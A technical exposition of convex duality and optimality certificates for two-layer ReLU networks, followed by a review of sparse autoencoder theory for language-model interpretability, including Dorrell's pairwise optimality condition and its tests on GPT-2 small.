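Suppose training on the earlier two data points, x = 1 with target 1 and x = −1 with target 2, at β = 0.5, has stopped at a single neuron with w = α = 0.71, which is active only on the first point. The second point contributes nothing to the gradient, because the neuron outputs zero there and still would after a small change in w. Extra neurons with all weights at zero would not help, since their gradients are zero too. The network predicts 0.5 and 0, so the residual is (0.5, 2). The loss is 2.125 and the weight decay is 0.25, so the objective is 2.375. The optimum is 1.25, but an engineer who hasn't solved the convex program doesn't know that.

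For every admissible ν, ν·y − ½‖ν‖² is a lower bound on the objective of any network. Pilanci and Ergen remark that the dual can therefore bound how far a network trained in the ordinary way is from the optimum. The residual is the natural ν to try, because the dual solution equals the residual at the optimum. Here ν is admissible if both entries lie between −0.5 and 0.5, but the second entry of the residual is four times the limit. The residual can be adjusted in several ways to make it admissible.

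| How we obtain ν | ν | Lower bound | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the residual using the largest singular value of X | (0.09, 0.34) | 0.709 | 1.666 |
| Shrink the residual until it is just admissible | (0.125, 0.5) | 0.992 | 1.383 |
| Clip each entry to the allowed range | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.125 |

The method in the first row works for any data set. If σ is the largest singular value of X, then |ν·(Xw)_+| is at most σ‖ν‖ for every unit vector w, so multiplying ν by β/(σ‖ν‖) makes it admissible. The second row requires the largest value of |ν·(Xw)_+| over unit vectors w, which is 2 here, while σ‖ν‖ is 2.92. Clipping gives the exact optimum only because the admissible set here is a square. In general, finding the best admissible ν means solving the dual problem.

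At a stationary point, the derivative with respect to each output weight is zero, so the residual ν satisfies ν·(Xw_j)_+ = βα_j. Multiplying by α_j and summing over the neurons shows that ν·f(X) equals the weight decay penalty, so the objective is exactly ν·y − ½‖ν‖². In the example this is 4.5 − 2.125 = 2.375. The dual value of a stationary network's residual therefore always equals the network's objective, and the network is optimal if the residual is admissible.

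If it isn't, let M be the largest value of |ν·(Xw)_+| over unit vectors and t = β/M. Shrinking ν by the factor t certifies a gap of

(1 − t) × (penalty + ½(1 − t)‖ν‖²)

For the stuck network, t = ¼ and the gap is 0.75 × (0.25 + 1.59) = 1.383, as in the table. When M exceeds β by 1%, the gap is about 1% of the penalty plus 0.005% of the squared residual, so a network with a nearly admissible residual is nearly optimal.

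A network narrower than the critical width keeps a gap no matter how long it trains. In this example, the best one-neuron network predicts 0 and 1.5. Its objective is 1.375, which leaves a gap of 0.125 that only a second neuron can close.

### The missing neuron

Adding a neuron that violates the constraint also improves the network. Adding a small amount c of a unit neuron w, with the right output sign, changes the objective at the rate β − |ν·(Xw)_+|. In the example, this rate is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 for w = −1. The full change is −1.5c + ½c², which is lowest at c = 1.5, where the objective drops by 1.125 to the optimum. The missing neuron therefore has input weight −1.22 and output weight 1.22.

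Checking only the neurons already in a stationary network cannot show whether the network is optimal, because each neuron, scaled to unit input weights, has |ν·(Xw_j)_+| equal to β either way. The existing neuron in the stuck network meets this condition, with a product of exactly 0.5.

With a complete list of activation patterns, we can search for a missing neuron one cone at a time. Mishkin and Pilanci describe a regression for computing the dual parameters ρ_i of a known optimal solution, and the same regression can check a network whose optimality is in doubt. For each pattern, it chooses ρ_i to minimize the norm from the finite dual, ‖Xᵀ(D_i ν + (2D_i − I)ρ_i)‖. If the minimum is above β, the vector inside the norm gives the direction of the neuron in that cone that most violates the dual constraint. Repeating the regression with −ν covers negative output weights. For a data matrix with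 100 examples and rank 3, the full check takes at most 19,804 regressions with 100 unknowns each. The regressions are independent, and the search can stop at the first violation.

If checking a sample of patterns turns up a neuron above the limit, the network is not optimal for a sufficiently wide architecture. Finding none doesn't prove that the network is optimal, because such a neuron may lie in a cone that wasn't sampled. For example, the stuck network is the optimum of a sampled program that contains only the first pattern, so a solver for that program would return ν = (0.5, 2) and report a gap of zero. The dual solution of a sampled program must therefore be checked against the remaining patterns before it can serve as a certificate of optimality.

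Kim and Pilanci's guarantee for random data does not fill this hole, because it says nothing about a particular network trained on particular data.

### Why the check is hard

When the number of inputs is large, listing the patterns is infeasible, so we need another way to find the largest value of |ν·(Xw)_+|. Wang and Pilanci (2023) show in *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training* that, if every entry of ν is non-negative, this problem amounts to finding the subset of the vectors ν_i x_i with the longest sum. For a neuron with unit weights w, ν·(Xw)_+ is the sum of the positive dot products between w and these vectors. The best w for a given subset points along the subset's sum, so the largest value of ν·(Xw)_+ is the length of the longest sum any subset can form.

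For the stuck network, the vectors are 0.5 and −2, and the longest sum uses −2 alone. Even in two dimensions, a search can miss the longest sum. Suppose the vectors are (3, 0), (−1, 2) and (−2, −1). The longest single vector is (3, 0), and adding either of the others to it gives a shorter sum. But the other two add up to (−3, 1), which has length 3.16. A search that starts from a neuron pointing along (3, 0) stops at 3, so if β is 3.1, the constraint appears to hold when it is actually violated.

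If each vector in the sum can have any weight between 0 and 1, the possible sums form a solid called a zonotope, and ν is admissible if this zonotope fits inside a ball of radius β around the origin. When ν has both positive and negative entries, each group gives its own zonotope. The constraint then limits the Hausdorff distance between the two, which is the greatest distance from a point of either solid to the nearest point of the other.

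Finding the longest sum is closely related to Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. We can turn any graph into a set of training inputs by giving each node an input with one coordinate per edge. The coordinate is 1 for the node at one end of the edge, −1 for the node at the other end, and 0 for all other nodes. When we add up the inputs for one group of nodes, the 1 and −1 for an edge inside the group cancel, an edge outside it contributes 0, and an edge leaving it contributes 1 or −1. The squared length of the sum is therefore the number of edges between the two groups.

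For a triangle, the inputs are (1, 0, 1), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, −1). Dividing the vertices into two groups cuts at most two of the three edges, so the longest sum of one group's inputs has length √2. If all the targets are 1 and the loss is squared, the all-zero network has the residual (1, 1, 1), and it is optimal exactly when β is at least √2. A fast way to verify that the all-zero network is optimal would therefore solve Max-Cut, which is NP-hard, so checking a solution can be as hard as finding one.

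Wang and Pilanci prove a stronger result for classification. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a network whose objective is within about 0.6% of the optimum. The theorem covers the hinge loss and some similar losses, but not the squared loss. It also covers the problem of fitting all labels with a fixed margin and the smallest weights. In the hard cases every label is 1, so the difficulty does not come from separating two classes.

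### Approximate checks

An upper bound on M is enough to certify a network. To get one, Wang and Pilanci use the semidefinite relaxation that Goemans and Williamson introduced for Max-Cut. This relaxation makes the problem convex by replacing each yes-or-no choice with a unit vector. When all entries of ν have the same sign, the resulting bound is at most √(π/2), or about 1.253, times M.

Even if a stationary network is exactly optimal, the relaxation may overestimate M by 25.3%. For squared loss, the gap formula then gives a certified gap of up to about 20% of the objective. The relaxation can also find missing neurons. Random rounding turns its solution into activation patterns, and if some neuron exceeds the limit by more than 25.3%, enough random draws will produce one that exceeds it. However, the semidefinite program has one unknown for each pair of examples, or about 50 million for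 10,000 examples.

The problem is easier on data sets where the inner product of two inputs is never negative if their labels agree and never positive if their labels differ. Adding an input to a sum of others from its class then never shortens the sum, so the longest sum for each class uses all its examples. The best neuron for one class is inactive on the other, and the optimal network has at most two neurons, one per class. Polynomial-time algorithms can find it to any accuracy.

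If we drop the condition on examples with the same label, Wang and Pilanci can still get within about 25.3% of the optimal value with high probability. Their network uses gated ReLUs, so its units need not be features of an ordinary ReLU network. For general data, the guarantee also depends on the sizes of the two zonotopes at the dual optimum. If c is the smaller size divided by the larger, the approximation factor grows from 1.253 to 1.253/(1 − c), or about 2.5 at c = 0.5. (The published theorem reverses the condition on c, which would wrongly allow any smaller value.) Finding c requires solving the dual, so this bound is of little help in checking a given network.

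### Recovering a planted network

To test whether features are correct, researchers generate the targets with a small "planted" network and check whether a much larger network recovers the planted neurons. In *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Model*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022) ask when the planted network is the only optimal one, up to reordering and splitting neurons. Most of their results concern networks that fit the data exactly with the smallest weights, which is the limit as weight decay approaches zero.

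The simplest planted model is linear, with y = Xw*. The trained network has ReLU neurons and one linear neuron, and weight decay applies to both. Ideally it would use only the linear neuron. Let ŵ be w* scaled to length one. By duality, the linear model is the unique optimum if some ν satisfies Xᵀν = ŵ and keeps every ReLU neuron strictly below the limit, which is 1 here. The shortest such vector is ν = X(XᵀX)⁻¹ŵ, and substituting it gives the *neural isometry condition*:

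‖Xᵀ D_j X (XᵀX)⁻¹ ŵ‖ < 1 for every pattern D_j

This is a certificate like the ones above, except that ν comes from the planted model instead of a trained network. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a different ν might work where this one fails.

When the columns of X are perpendicular and have length one, XᵀX is the identity matrix. With random data, the only pattern that can then break the condition is the one in which every example is active, for which the left side equals 1. If n inputs in d dimensions are random and symmetric around the origin, the chance that some neuron is active on all of them is the number of patterns divided by 2ⁿ. For d = 10, this is 91% at n = 15, 50% at n = 20, 3% at n = 30 and 0.05% at n = 40, so the switch from failure to success happens around n = 2d.

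| Planted model | Data | Examples needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear neuron | Gaussian, or random with perpendicular columns | n > 2d | Proof |
| All linear neurons at once | Random with perpendicular columns | n > 7.613d | Proof for large n and d |
| One ReLU neuron, with normalization | Gaussian | n > 2d | Proof |
| One ReLU neuron, without normalization | Gaussian | n → ∞ with d fixed | Proof |
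| Two perpendicular ReLU neurons, with normalization | Gaussian | About 4d | Simulation; proof only for n → ∞ |
| Three ReLU neurons, with normalization | Gaussian | About 6d | Simulation |

The second row requires more data because one training set must work for every possible w*. Every ReLU neuron must then be inactive on at least d examples, so that those examples can distinguish it from a linear neuron.

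Normalization means dividing the vector of a neuron's outputs on the training data by its length and multiplying by a trainable scale. It simplifies the condition for a single planted ReLU neuron, which then holds if no other pattern D_j allows a linear model v with D_j X v = y. Such a pattern would have to include every example on which the planted neuron is active, and v would have to match w* on all of them. About half of the n examples are active, so if n is more than 2d, the active examples determine all d weights and v must equal w*.

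Wang and colleagues state in their summary that recovery of a linear model fails with high probability when n is below 2d, but for ReLU networks their detailed theorem requires the planted model's outputs to be non-negative on every training example. Only then does a ReLU neuron with the weights w* produce the same training outputs with the same objective value. If w* is chosen independently of the data, the outputs are all non-negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a billion at n = 30. For other planted models, they prove that the linear neuron is still the unique optimum when n is between d and 2d. Failure below 2d is typical of gated ReLU networks, where a unit whose gate is open on every example can output Xw* whatever the signs of its entries.

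In simulations from 2022, with up to 400 examples and 100 inputs, the transition for gated networks lay between 2d and 3d. The simulations sampled patterns at random and separately checked the pattern with every example active. The researchers also tested the isometry condition for several neurons only on random patterns, so passing the test does not prove that the condition holds.

Wang and colleagues also allow noise in the targets. Let η be the length of the planted model's output. The optimal normalized network still has only a linear neuron if the noise is at most η/14, the training set has at least 1,024 examples per input times a logarithmic factor, and β lies in a certain range. However, at the largest permitted noise, the range for β shrinks to a single value and the bound on the error in the weights is 1.07η, which is larger than the signal. At that noise level, the theorem guarantees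 that the network is linear but not that its weights are close to the planted ones.

These results describe the optimum, which training may not reach. In the same study, the researchers trained networks of n + 1 neurons with AdamW for 400 epochs. Test error roughly followed the predicted transition, but the distance between the learned and the planted linear neuron did not. A network can therefore predict fairly well without recovering the planted feature.

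### Recovering individual weights

The September 2025 paper *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* studies planted networks in which most individual weights are zero, so each neuron depends on only a few inputs. These neurons would be easier to interpret than the dense ones that remain under the group penalty.

The method fixes a list of activation patterns and puts the blocks D_1X, …, D_PX side by side in a matrix A, with each column scaled to length one. The network is then a long coefficient vector z with few non-zero entries, and the targets are Az. Iterative hard thresholding alternates between two steps:

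1. Take a gradient step on the squared error ½‖Az − y‖².
2. Keep the largest entries of z and set the rest to zero.

The method uses neither weight decay nor cone constraints. The number of entries it keeps limits the size of the network, and a careful implementation needs to store only those entries. If the planted network has s non-zero weights, the theorem guarantees that the method recovers them with high probability when the data are normally distributed and the network has one output. The theorem requires the method to keep at least 32s entries in each step. It also requires that every pattern in the list be active on at least a fixed share of the examples, and that any two patterns differ on at least a share γ of them.

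These conditions are very demanding. The theorem also assumes that the list contains every pattern that sufficiently sparse weights can produce. If we gradually rotate the weight vector of a neuron with two non-zero weights, its pattern changes by one example at a time, so neighbouring patterns differ on only one example and γ can be at most 1/n. The list would also be very long. With 50,000 examples and 100 inputs, neurons with two non-zero weights alone have up to 495 million patterns.

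The proof also needs a lot of data. It relies on the columns of A being nearly independent in groups of at least 65s, and the bound that ensures this is positive only if 65s is less than the fourth root of n, the number of examples. Even with a single non-zero weight (s = 1), n must be about 18 million. The paper calls its sample requirement modest, but that describes only the number of examples needed for the conditions on the patterns.

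The experiments use a more practical version that keeps only s entries, starts from random patterns and updates them as the weights change. In one test, the planted network had 100 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and a budget of 500 non-zero weights. The table shows how closely the trained network's outputs matched the planted network's after 100 steps, measured as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. A ratio of 20 dB means a typical error of a tenth of the largest output.

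| Patterns updated | Match after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Every 1 to 4 steps | 161.4 dB |
| Every 5 steps | 36.6 dB |
| Every 10 steps | 28.4 dB |
| Never | 19.9 dB |

A score of 161 dB is a match up to rounding error, and updating the patterns every five steps also reached that score after 135 steps. With fixed patterns, the problem is convex, but the random list is too short to contain the right ones. Success therefore depends on updating the patterns, but this makes the problem non-convex again, and the theorem does not cover it. The scores also compare outputs rather than weights, so they are only indirect evidence that the method recovered the planted features.

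The baseline was iterative magnitude pruning, which trains a dense network, then repeatedly removes the smallest weights and retrains. On distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones with 10 neurons and 100 non-zero weights, hard thresholding reached 99.2% test accuracy in 1.7 seconds, while pruning took 20.6 seconds and scored 50.2%, no better than guessing. The task is so easy that such a low score probably means pruning had cut every path through the network. On all ten digits, with 1,000 non-zero weights, hard thresholding scored 88.7% against pruning's 77.7% but took three times as long.

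### Meaning and new inputs

The smallest network in these experiments has one neuron that uses a single pixel, and it distinguishes zeros from ones with 98.85% accuracy. The pixel is presumably near the centre of the image, where a one has ink and a zero has a hole. We infer this from what we know about digits, but we could not use a duality gap or a recovery theorem to determine whether the neuron detects a vertical stroke, the absence of a hole or just ink at that position.

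A certificate also doesn't check whether the targets are correct. If someone had mistakenly recorded the second target in the two-point example as −2 instead of 2, the optimal network would contain the neuron (−1.22, −1.22), and the dual would certify the network as optimal with a gap of zero, even though that neuron came from a recording error.

The dual constraint involves only a neuron's outputs on the training examples, so satisfying it does not establish how a feature behaves on new inputs. The constant network and the two ramps discussed earlier both have a gap of zero, but their predictions differ widely away from the training data. Recovering a planted network does establish how it behaves on new inputs, as long as the same planted network generates the new targets. Real data usually has no such network to recover, so an engineer can test a feature on new inputs only by collecting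 them and comparing the network's predictions with the actual outcomes.

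## Sparse autoencoders and the features of large language models

To study the features of a large language model, researchers usually train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's internal activations and examine the autoencoder's units. They cannot read the features from the model's own neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is one recent application of this method. Researchers also cannot check the features against a planted network, because nobody knows in advance which features a large language model contains.

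### What a sparse autoencoder minimizes

For each token (a word or part of a word), a layer of the language model produces a vector x, which has 768 entries in the small version of GPT-2. The autoencoder turns x into a list of non-negative numbers z, called the code, and tries to rebuild x from it:

z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W z + b

The column w_k of the dictionary W is the direction of unit k, and z_k is the unit's activity. The dictionary has many more columns than x has entries, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) specifies for its own models. In the standard version, training minimizes the average over all tokens of

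‖x̂ − x‖² + 2λ Σ z_k

where every w_k has length one. Since activities cannot be negative, their sum is the lasso penalty, and it sets most of them to zero on any one token. Weight decay in a two-layer network limits which neurons exist, whereas this penalty mainly limits which units are active at the same time.

In this section, a feature is a unit of the autoencoder, together with its direction and activities. *Position* (2025) distinguishes features from concepts, which are descriptions in ordinary language. The theory below is about features, so it cannot be used to judge whether "mentions of dogs" is a good description of one.

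Sparse autoencoders have several known oddities, which Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, tries to explain from the loss alone:

- **Feature splitting.** Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that a feature for base64 text in a small autoencoder became separate features for digits, letters and ASCII characters in a larger one.
- **Feature absorption.** Chanin and colleagues found that a feature for words starting with S can stay silent on the word "short" when "short" has a feature of its own.
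- **Opposite pairs.** Sun and colleagues found features in Gemma 2 that are active on 10 to 50% of tokens and come in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

Because features split as the dictionary gets wider, the list of features depends on the width the researcher chooses. The language model may therefore represent base64 text even if the dictionary has no general feature for it.

### A loss that depends only on similarities

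Dorrell drops the encoder and allows any non-negative code for each token. The resulting problem is dictionary learning, which is older, and its optimum is at least as good as that of an autoencoder with the same width and penalty.

The reformulation begins with the same balancing step as the two-layer theorem, applied to w_k and unit k's activities. It allows us to drop the condition that w_k has length one and replace the penalty by

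(λ/N) Σ_k (‖w_k‖² + s_k²)

where N is the number of tokens and s_k is the sum of unit k's activities over all of them. At the best scaling, ‖w_k‖ = s_k, and the penalty equals the original one.

For fixed codes, finding W is now linear regression with a squared penalty, which has an explicit solution. Substituting it leaves a loss in the codes alone. Let Z be the matrix with one column of activities per token, and let Q = ZᵀZ be the N × N matrix of dot products between codes. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is

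trace[(λI + Q̄)⁻¹ G] + the sum of all entries of Q

where G holds the dot products between the activation vectors x, and both G and Q̄ use vectors with their averages subtracted. The first term measures how badly the codes predict the activations. The second is Σ_k s_k², written in terms of Q. Both are convex in Q.

The set of allowed matrices is convex only if the dictionary is wide enough. We can produce the average of two allowed matrices Q and Q′ by combining the units of their dictionaries and dividing the activities by √2. This doubles the number of units, but by Carathéodory's theorem a dictionary never needs more than N(N+1)/2 of them, the number of independent entries in Q. With at least that many units, the problem is convex in Q. It stays convex if we put the ReLU encoder back, because scaling a unit's encoder weights and bias scales its activities by the same factor.

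These widths are far larger than any researchers use. Dorrell tests autoencoders on samples of 65,024 tokens, for which N(N+1)/2 is 2.1 billion, while the main autoencoder has 24,576 units. Even with enough units, a general solver has to check whether a candidate Q comes from non-negative codes. For up to four tokens, it does if it has no negative entries and no negative eigenvalues. With five or more tokens, Q can meet both conditions without coming from non-negative codes, and the general test is NP-hard. Dorrell therefore presents the reformulation as a theoretical tool.

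### Convex Efficient Coding

The method comes from neuroscience. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extended an idea of Sengupta and colleagues (2018) to a family of problems in which a population of neurons represents data while minimizing a penalty on activity and weights. The paper shows that these problems are convex in Q and lists the sparse autoencoder as one of them. It assumes only that there are at least as many units as data points, N. With N units, Q can have any rank, but if all activities must be non-negative and N is at least five, some matrices need more than N units. The June paper corrects the minimum to N(N+1)/2.

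Their main theorem concerns when an autoencoder recovers the "sources" that generated its data. Each data point is a sum of fixed directions, one per source, each multiplied by that source's value. The autoencoder has non-negative activities, must rebuild the data exactly, and minimizes the squares of its activities and weights. Recovery means that each unit responds to at most one source and every source has a unit that responds to it.

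With two sources, each data point can be plotted by its source values. If the sources vary independently over their full ranges, the points fill a rectangle. If the extremes of one source never occur with those of the other, the corners are missing. Dorrell and colleagues define an ellipse from the covariance of the sources, the strength of the weight penalty and the angles between the source directions. The autoencoder recovers the sources if and only if the convex hull of the points contains this ellipse and the two boundaries satisfy a technical condition on where they touch. They call such sources "tightly scattered". As far as they know, this is the first necessary and sufficient condition for a problem of this type.

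The theorem does not cover the sparse autoencoders used on language models. It assumes a penalty on squared activities instead of on their sum. It also requires fewer sources than the data have dimensions, but researchers use wide dictionaries because they believe that language models represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

A second theorem concerns the step from Q back to individual units, which need not be unique. If two units have activities (2, 1) and (1, 2) on two tokens, then

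Q = [5 4; 4 5]

Units with activities (2.24, 1.79) and (0, 1.34) give the same Q and therefore the same loss. Any rotation of the codes leaves Q unchanged, but it is allowed only if all activities stay non-negative. Adding one token for each original unit, on which only that unit is active, rules out every rotation except swapping the units. Dorrell and colleagues prove that a similar scattering condition on the activities makes the units unique up to reordering.

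### Why a feature needs to appear alone

In the June paper, Dorrell derives a condition that every pair of features in an optimal dictionary must satisfy. Suppose a dictionary has a "dog" unit and a "labrador" unit, and the labrador unit is active only on tokens where the dog unit is active too. We can tilt the labrador unit slightly towards the dog unit and reduce the dog unit's activity to compensate:

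w_lab → w_lab + ε w_dog
z_dog → z_dog − ε z_lab

The reconstructions do not change. For small ε, the dog unit's activity stays non-negative, because it was positive wherever the labrador unit is active. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The dog unit's penalty falls by ε times the total activity of the labrador unit. The labrador unit's direction becomes longer by about εc, which raises its penalty by only c times that amount. The loss therefore falls unless c = 1, when the two units have the same direction.

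If "labrador" sometimes occurs without "dog", the same change would make the dog unit's activity negative on those tokens. Preventing that requires raising the dog unit's activity everywhere and subtracting the increase through the bias b, which costs more. Let u be the labrador unit's activity divided by its average over all tokens. On the tokens where the dog unit is off, an optimal dictionary must satisfy

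smallest u ≤ 1 − c ≤ largest u

The lower limit comes from the opposite change and matters only if the two units are never off together. Dorrell's full condition covers all the other units at once and requires a vector of cosines to lie in the convex hull of the normalized codes from tokens where the chosen unit is off.

Splitting and absorption are two ways of satisfying this condition. Splitting replaces the "dog" unit with separate units for labradors, poodles and so on, which are never active together. Absorption keeps the dog unit but makes it inactive on labradors, so it means "dog, but not a labrador". If the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular and both units have activity 1, a single unit along the diagonal can reconstruct the same vector with activity 1.41 instead of a total of 2, which lowers the penalty on that token by 29%. The absence of a general feature in an autoencoder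 is therefore not evidence that the language model lacks the concept.

If "labrador" is left out of the dictionary, a similar condition on the reconstruction errors still forces the dog unit to include part of the labrador direction, even when the two directions are perpendicular.

### One unit per ray

Adding more units splits features further until the dictionary amounts to a list of its data. By the triangle inequality, a group of active units that reconstructs a vector p has a total activity of at least ‖p‖, and a single unit pointing along p achieves exactly ‖p‖. With enough units, the best choice for a token at offset v = x − b is therefore one unit along v, with activity ‖v‖ − λ, or zero if v is shorter than λ.

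For example, when v = (3, 4) and λ = 0.5, the lowest loss for two units along the axes is 6.5, with activities 2.5 and 3.5. A single unit along (0.6, 0.8) with activity 4.5 has a loss of 4.75.

Tokens can share a unit only if they lie on the same ray from b, so the smallest globally optimal dictionary has one unit for each ray that contains a token farther than λ from b. Dorrell also finds the best b, which approaches the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, as λ tends to zero. On points arranged in a two-dimensional cross, b settles at the centre, and a dictionary trained with 30 units uses only four, one for each arm.

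The same result explains the opposite pairs. If the data vary along only one dimension, b is the ordinary median. When more than half of the data equal the minimum value, so does the median, and one unit pointing away from it is enough. Otherwise the data lie on both sides of the median, and the dictionary needs two opposite units. Each is then active on at most about half of the data, which is consistent with what Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2.

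There is also an easy test of whether a dictionary could benefit from more units. Let r be the difference between a token's vector and its reconstruction. Adding a unit that responds to this token alone, with activity a and direction along r, changes the token's loss by

a² − 2a(‖r‖ − λ)

This is negative for small a whenever ‖r‖ > λ. Dorrell proves that a locally optimal dictionary is globally optimal if no token has an error longer than λ. Searching for a missing neuron is NP-hard in a ReLU network, but here it takes only one pass through the data, because a code without an encoder can be nonzero on any one token and zero on all the others.

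The GPT-2 autoencoder almost certainly fails this test. Its λ is about 2.3 for a typical token, while the errors have a standard deviation of about 3 along their largest direction alone. Adding more units would lower the loss, so the current list of features does not reflect a natural stopping point.

The encoder of a standard autoencoder can prevent it from reaching the one-unit-per-ray solution. A ReLU unit that outputs zero on (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also output zero on their midpoint, (1, 1), so no unit can be active on the midpoint alone. The encoder therefore limits how far features can split, but Dorrell's theory does not determine where splitting stops.

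### The test on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an autoencoder trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On new samples from it, about 3,700 features were active on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of the 14 million ordered pairs of these features violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% raised the number of pairs to 77 million, again without a violation.

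He then applied the same autoencoder to other layers, where its features need not fit.

| Layer | Share of variance not reconstructed | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (trained on) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

Of the 22 violations at layer 6, 18 involve the same feature. At layer 6 this feature is active on every token in the first 40 positions of a text, compared with 6 to 38% of them at layer 8. Other features that respond only to early tokens are therefore never active without it at layer 6.

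Changing the text has a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but German and French Wikipedia and computer code did. For example, one feature responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French text it is active so often that a feature for words like "as" is never active without it, although the two are hardly ever active together on English text.

Dorrell also tested larger sets of features together, starting from the 25 features closest to failing on each data set. No set failed on English, German or French text. Sets built around two of the 25 features failed on code, and sets built around three failed on Python code. In the separate test on reconstruction errors, a ratio above 1 means the errors are inconsistent with the λ used in training. The ratio was between 0.19 and 0.35 on OpenWebText and on English, German and French Wikipedia, and between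 1.0 and 1.9 on code.

Dorrell summarizes these results as increasing failure on more distant data. That fits the layers below 8, but layer 10 has only three violations even though the autoencoder reconstructs it worse than predicting the average would. Reconstruction error also rises earlier than the number of violations. At layer 7 it has already doubled, but no pair fails.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a dictionary is optimal, because the condition depends on the largest activity on any token. For example, if a feature is active on 0.5% of tokens and perpendicular to another feature, the pair passes as long as the first feature reaches 0.5% of its usual strength on at least one token where the other is off. The test mostly detects strict hierarchies, and a dictionary without them could still be far from optimal.

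Neither kind of test checks whether the language model uses the features. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) addresses this by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and running the rest of the language model on it. The model's predictions then depend on whether the reconstruction preserves the information the later layers use.

### Biconvexity and spurious minima

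Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the other route and assume that true features exist. Each activation vector is a non-negative combination of n fixed directions, and each true feature is zero on at least a share S of inputs. If S is close enough to 1, two features rarely occur together, and the loss is approximately a sum over single features:

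Σ_d M_d ‖v_d − W σ(W_enc v_d)‖²

Here v_d is the direction of true feature d, M_d is a weight that depends on how often and how strongly that feature occurs alone, and σ is the activation function. The loss has no penalty on activity, so any sparsity has to come from σ. The framework also covers related methods whose target differs from the input.

Tang and colleagues define an activation pattern as the list of true features that switch on each unit. For a fixed pattern, the loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is held fixed. This property, called biconvexity, is weaker than convexity because the loss can still rise before it falls when both change together.

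They give an example with two true features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two units, of which only the more active one may respond to an input. Suppose the first unit responds to both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the second unit is dead. The loss is 1, although a dictionary with one unit per feature would have a loss of zero. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss as long as the first unit still responds to both features and the second to neither. They prove that such partial minima exist for every achievable activation pattern that divides the true features among the units and gives some unit more than one.

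Training can sometimes leave a partial minimum without raising the loss. In the example, we can gradually turn the first unit towards (1, 0), adjusting encoder and decoder together, while the loss stays at 1. Once the first unit no longer responds to (0, 1), the second can take over that feature and lower the loss. Because the path is flat at first, gradient descent would need some disturbance to start moving along it. Restarting dead units is one such disturbance, and Tang and colleagues report that it lowered the final loss of an autoencoder with 131,072 units trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

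They also show that the approximate loss can be zero even if no unit matches a true feature, because the equations for zero loss have many solutions when there are more units than features. To narrow down the solutions, they propose feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls some units towards directions known to be meaningful. They test it on synthetic data with 1,000 true features in 768 dimensions, using dictionaries of 16,000 units. A true feature counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with some unit's direction is above 0.95, and the scores exclude the features used as anchors.

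| Method | Recovered | Recovered with anchoring | Average best cosine without anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 0% | 0% | 0.205 |
| Only the k most active units respond (TopK) | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.983 |
| Crosscoder (several layers at once) | 56.4% | 57.7% | 0.940 |
| Transcoder (predicts a layer's output) | 23.6% | 25.1% | 0.838 |

Anchoring helps by at most a few points here, far less than the choice of method. The best match among 16,000 random directions would have an average cosine of about 0.15, so the ReLU autoencoder learned almost nothing about the true features. Such a low score suggests that the penalty strength was badly chosen, and it is weak evidence about ReLU autoencoders in general. The approximation theorem also does not apply to this benchmark, because it requires an average of at most one active feature, and about ten are active at once when S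 = 0.99. Its error bound would be 100 times the largest possible loss on an input.

The two theories disagree about absorption. Tang and colleagues describe it as a pattern in which training can get stuck, so a better optimizer might avoid it. In Dorrell's theory, absorption is part of the optimal solution, so better optimization would make it more common. They differ partly because only Dorrell's loss includes the activity penalty that makes absorption optimal. Counting absorbed features as the same autoencoder trains for longer, at a fixed width and penalty, would help distinguish the two explanations.

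### Similarities and activation patterns compared

Pilanci and Ergen's convex program and Dorrell's reformulation describe different things, but both start by balancing the two sides of a unit and become convex through a change of variables.

| | Activation patterns | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Given in advance | Inputs, targets and the finite list of patterns | The activations to rebuild |
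| What the solver chooses | A weight vector for each pattern and output sign, most of them zero | An N × N matrix Q |
| Units needed to reach the convex optimum | m*, at most n | One per ray, at most N |
| Unique at the optimum (squared loss) | Training predictions, and one direction per pattern and sign | The rebuilt activations |
| Main obstacle | The number of patterns | Testing whether Q is allowed |

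Pilanci and Ergen's program selects from a fixed list of patterns, which *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (2023) describes as gates. Dorrell's program has no such list. Q shows which tokens have similar codes but does not identify any unit.

Q need not be unique. Suppose two tokens lie on the same ray and each needs an activity of 1. They can share a unit or use separate ones, with the same loss. After balancing, every entry of Q is ½ if they share a unit, and Q is the identity matrix if they don't. The reconstructed activations are still unique, for the same reason that a ReLU network's training predictions are.

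Adding neurons to a ReLU network cannot improve the objective once the network reaches the critical width, but adding units to a dictionary keeps lowering the loss until every ray has its own unit. For a given b, the units' directions are then fully determined, but they only repeat the directions of the data.

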